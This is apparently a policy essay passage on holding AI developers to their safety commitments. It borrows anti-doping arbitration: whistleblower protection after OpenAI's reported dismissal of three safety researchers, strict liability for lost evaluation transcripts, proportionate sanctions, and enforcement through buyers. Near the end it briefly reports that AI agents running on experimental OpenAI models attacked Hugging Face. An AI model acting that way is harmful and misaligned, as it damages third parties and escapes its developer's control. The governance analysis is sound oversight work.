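A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such cases from outside. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

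The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

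The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, and it may have legitimate reasons, since companies need to protect secrets from people involved in reviews. Homewood and colleagues recount how an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to get at a bank's data. But an employee has to decide whether to talk to an evaluator without the full facts. If colleagues have lost their jobs after such conversations, the employee is safer staying silent, whatever the employer's real reason was.

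California's whistleblower protections leave gaps. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bars a developer from stopping covered employees from disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger the public or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An employee who sues can get an injunction and legal fees, but no damages under this law. The law protects disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it does not obviously protect disclosures to a private evaluator like METR.

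The anti-doping Code treats retaliation against someone who reports doping as a separate violation. An AI procedure could adopt this rule with some changes. Before the review, the developer and the reviewer would agree in writing on what staff may share and how. If the developer then dismissed someone who had spoken to the reviewer, it would have to show the tribunal, in private if necessary, that it had another reason. Staff would not be free to leak whatever they liked. OpenAI could have used such a hearing to prove its account, and the researchers could have challenged that account without arguing the case on social media.

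Some employees would stay silent even under a good rule. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may also want to protect their pay, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Anonymous surveys and private interviews could help a little, but in a team of five, everyone may be able to guess who talked.

### The hearing

The compliance body would have to prove its case to arbitrators it did not control. In the invented case, the developer admits that the transcripts are missing, so that part is easy to prove, and the balance of probabilities is a fair standard for it. If the body also accused the developer of deleting the transcripts on purpose, the arbitrators should demand stronger evidence, because that accusation is closer to fraud than to poor record-keeping.

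The panel would need at least one member who understands AI testing, and it would need to see confidential material such as the deletion records. RUSADA complained that WADA had withheld files from it, but an AI developer would not be at that disadvantage, because the confidential material would be its own. The panel could appoint a neutral expert to read the records at the developer's office and answer questions from both sides. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors, in which only some members of the team see the most sensitive information, and do so on site.

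Choosing the arbitrators would be harder. A list drawn up by developers would have the same weakness as the CAS list, which sports bodies have heavily influenced. Few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for auditors who move to or from the industry. The same rule would suit arbitrators, though it would leave even fewer candidates.

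### Strict liability for lost records

The contractor deleted the files without permission, so the developer's best argument is that a finding of breach would punish it for someone else's mistake. CAS rejected the same argument from RUSADA about the Moscow data, because agencies could otherwise escape responsibility by blaming their governments.

Strict liability is easier to justify against the developer than it was against RUSADA, which had no control over the laboratory or the officials who guarded it. The developer chose the contractor and gave it permission to delete files. It was also in the best position to prevent the loss, because it could have kept a second copy of the text files elsewhere at very little cost compared with training a model.

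A rule based on fault would be hard to apply. A developer could write a good record-keeping policy, hire a careless contractor, and cite the policy in its defense when records were lost. The compliance body would then have to prove negligence using emails and storage records that the developer also controlled. A developer with bad results might therefore benefit from losing them. Strict liability removes that incentive as long as losing the records is at least as bad for the developer as disclosing them.

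The objection is much stronger in some other cases. A hacker might destroy both copies despite good security, or a court might order the developer to delete transcripts containing personal data. CAS held RUSADA liable partly to put pressure on the Russian authorities, but punishing a developer would put no pressure on a hacker. For such cases, anti-doping's rules for athletes are a better guide than its rules for agencies. An athlete who proves they were not at fault at all has still committed a violation but receives no ban. Similarly, a developer that proved it had kept independent copies and could not have prevented their loss would still have broken its promise, but would only have to repeat the test.

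The missing files prove that the developer broke its promise to keep records, but the panel should not infer from them that the model succeeded at a dangerous task. Counting every lost attempt as a success would treat a storage error as evidence of a weapons risk. The fairest solution is to count the lost attempts as if the developer had never made them. The developer then has 100 attempts per task instead of the 200 it promised, so it was not entitled to release the model.

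Strict liability may lead developers to promise less. This side effect is more serious for AI than for sport because a developer largely chooses what goes into its framework, whereas athletes cannot write their own anti-doping rules. If losing a transcript can lead to a finding of breach, a developer's lawyers may advise it not to promise to keep transcripts. A common minimum for keeping records would prevent this, but developers would have to agree on one or a legislature would have to impose it.

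The other is that developers may hide their losses. Anthropic reported in August that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a procedure should encourage that kind of honesty. If a developer that reports a loss fares no better than one that conceals it, fewer will report. The panel should reduce the consequences substantially for prompt disclosure and increase them for concealment. In the invented case, the developer did not report the loss and withheld the deletion records, so it would get no reduction. If the panel believed the engineer's account of the backups, it would have a reason to increase the consequences.

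### Choosing a consequence

A proportionate consequence here would mainly replace the lost evidence and make another loss unlikely.

| Possible measure | What it would achieve | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every task under outside supervision, with 400 attempts each | Replaces the evidence and makes losing it unprofitable | The developer |
| Send a copy of each new transcript to an outside custodian within a day | Makes another loss unlikely | The developer, which also takes on some security risk |
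| Publish the finding | Lets customers and investors judge the developer | The developer |
| Fine the developer | Deters carelessness if the fine is large enough | The developer |
| Withdraw the model until the tests are complete | Protects the public if the lost files concealed a success | The developer and its customers |
| Forbid new models for a year | Deters strongly, but does nothing to restore the evidence | The developer, its customers and its staff |

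The first three measures, a moderate fine and the costs of the case would probably be enough. The developer should also have to turn on the promised safeguard while it repeats the tests, because it has not shown that it was entitled to leave the safeguard off. Withdrawing the model would be justified if a repeated test produced a success while the safeguard was still off, or if the developer missed the new deadline. WADA makes its consequences harsher after 12 months and again after 24, but for AI these steps should come after weeks.

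Customers are in a similar position to the Russian athletes in 2020. A hospital that relies on the model did not delete anything, and a sudden withdrawal could harm its patients. But leaving a dangerous model in use could do the public much more harm than letting an innocent athlete compete as a neutral, which is somewhat unfair to rivals. The panel should give more weight to the innocent customers when the evidence of danger is weak, as it is here.

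A fine is hard to set. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the penalty clause does not specify how to count violations. The deletion could count as one violation, 40 (one for each task) or 4,000, making the maximum fine $1 million, $40 million or $4 billion. A developer would want to know which before signing anything. For lesser breaches, WADA avoids this problem by linking the cap to the signatory's budget. A cap based on the developer's revenue would work better than a fixed sum, which a large company could treat as the cost of careless storage.

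### Who would make the ruling count

The panel can order the developer to repeat its tests, but if the developer refuses, others must enforce the ruling. In sport, the other signatories do this, and a country excluded from the Olympic Games has no equivalent competition to enter.

AI developers have no common event that could exclude them. The closest counterparts to event organisers are the organisations that buy, insure or host their models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. A government department or a bank could go further by stating in its contracts that it will not adopt new models from a developer with an unresolved finding against it. This would not need a new law, and the developer would know the consequence of defying a ruling before it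 broke its promise.

These buyers would be less reliable than sports federations at enforcing a finding. A developer that loses one customer can look for another, and a buyer that has built its business around a model may overlook the finding. The large cloud companies have more power over smaller developers, but several of them build competing models. If they agreed to shut out a rival, competition authorities might reasonably ask whether safety was the real motive.

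Developers may find it easier to agree on a common code if it covers only procedure. They disagree about which dangers to test for and where to set the limits, and the science is still changing. Each developer could settle those questions in its own framework and sign a shorter agreement on keeping transcripts, giving reviewers access, responding to notices and accepting a panel's decision. Developers that signed the EU code have already accepted a common text, although they did not agree to private arbitration. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that a developer's attitude can change after a bad enough incident.

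Even under a well-supported code, barring a developer from selling a model would be less effective than barring an athlete from competing. An athlete has to compete to benefit from doping, so exclusion removes most of the reward, but a developer can benefit from a model it never sells by using it for its own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, and a ban on sales would not have stopped them. To deal with models like these, a panel would need the power to restrict testing and internal use, and someone inside the company would have to be able to check that the developer obeyed.
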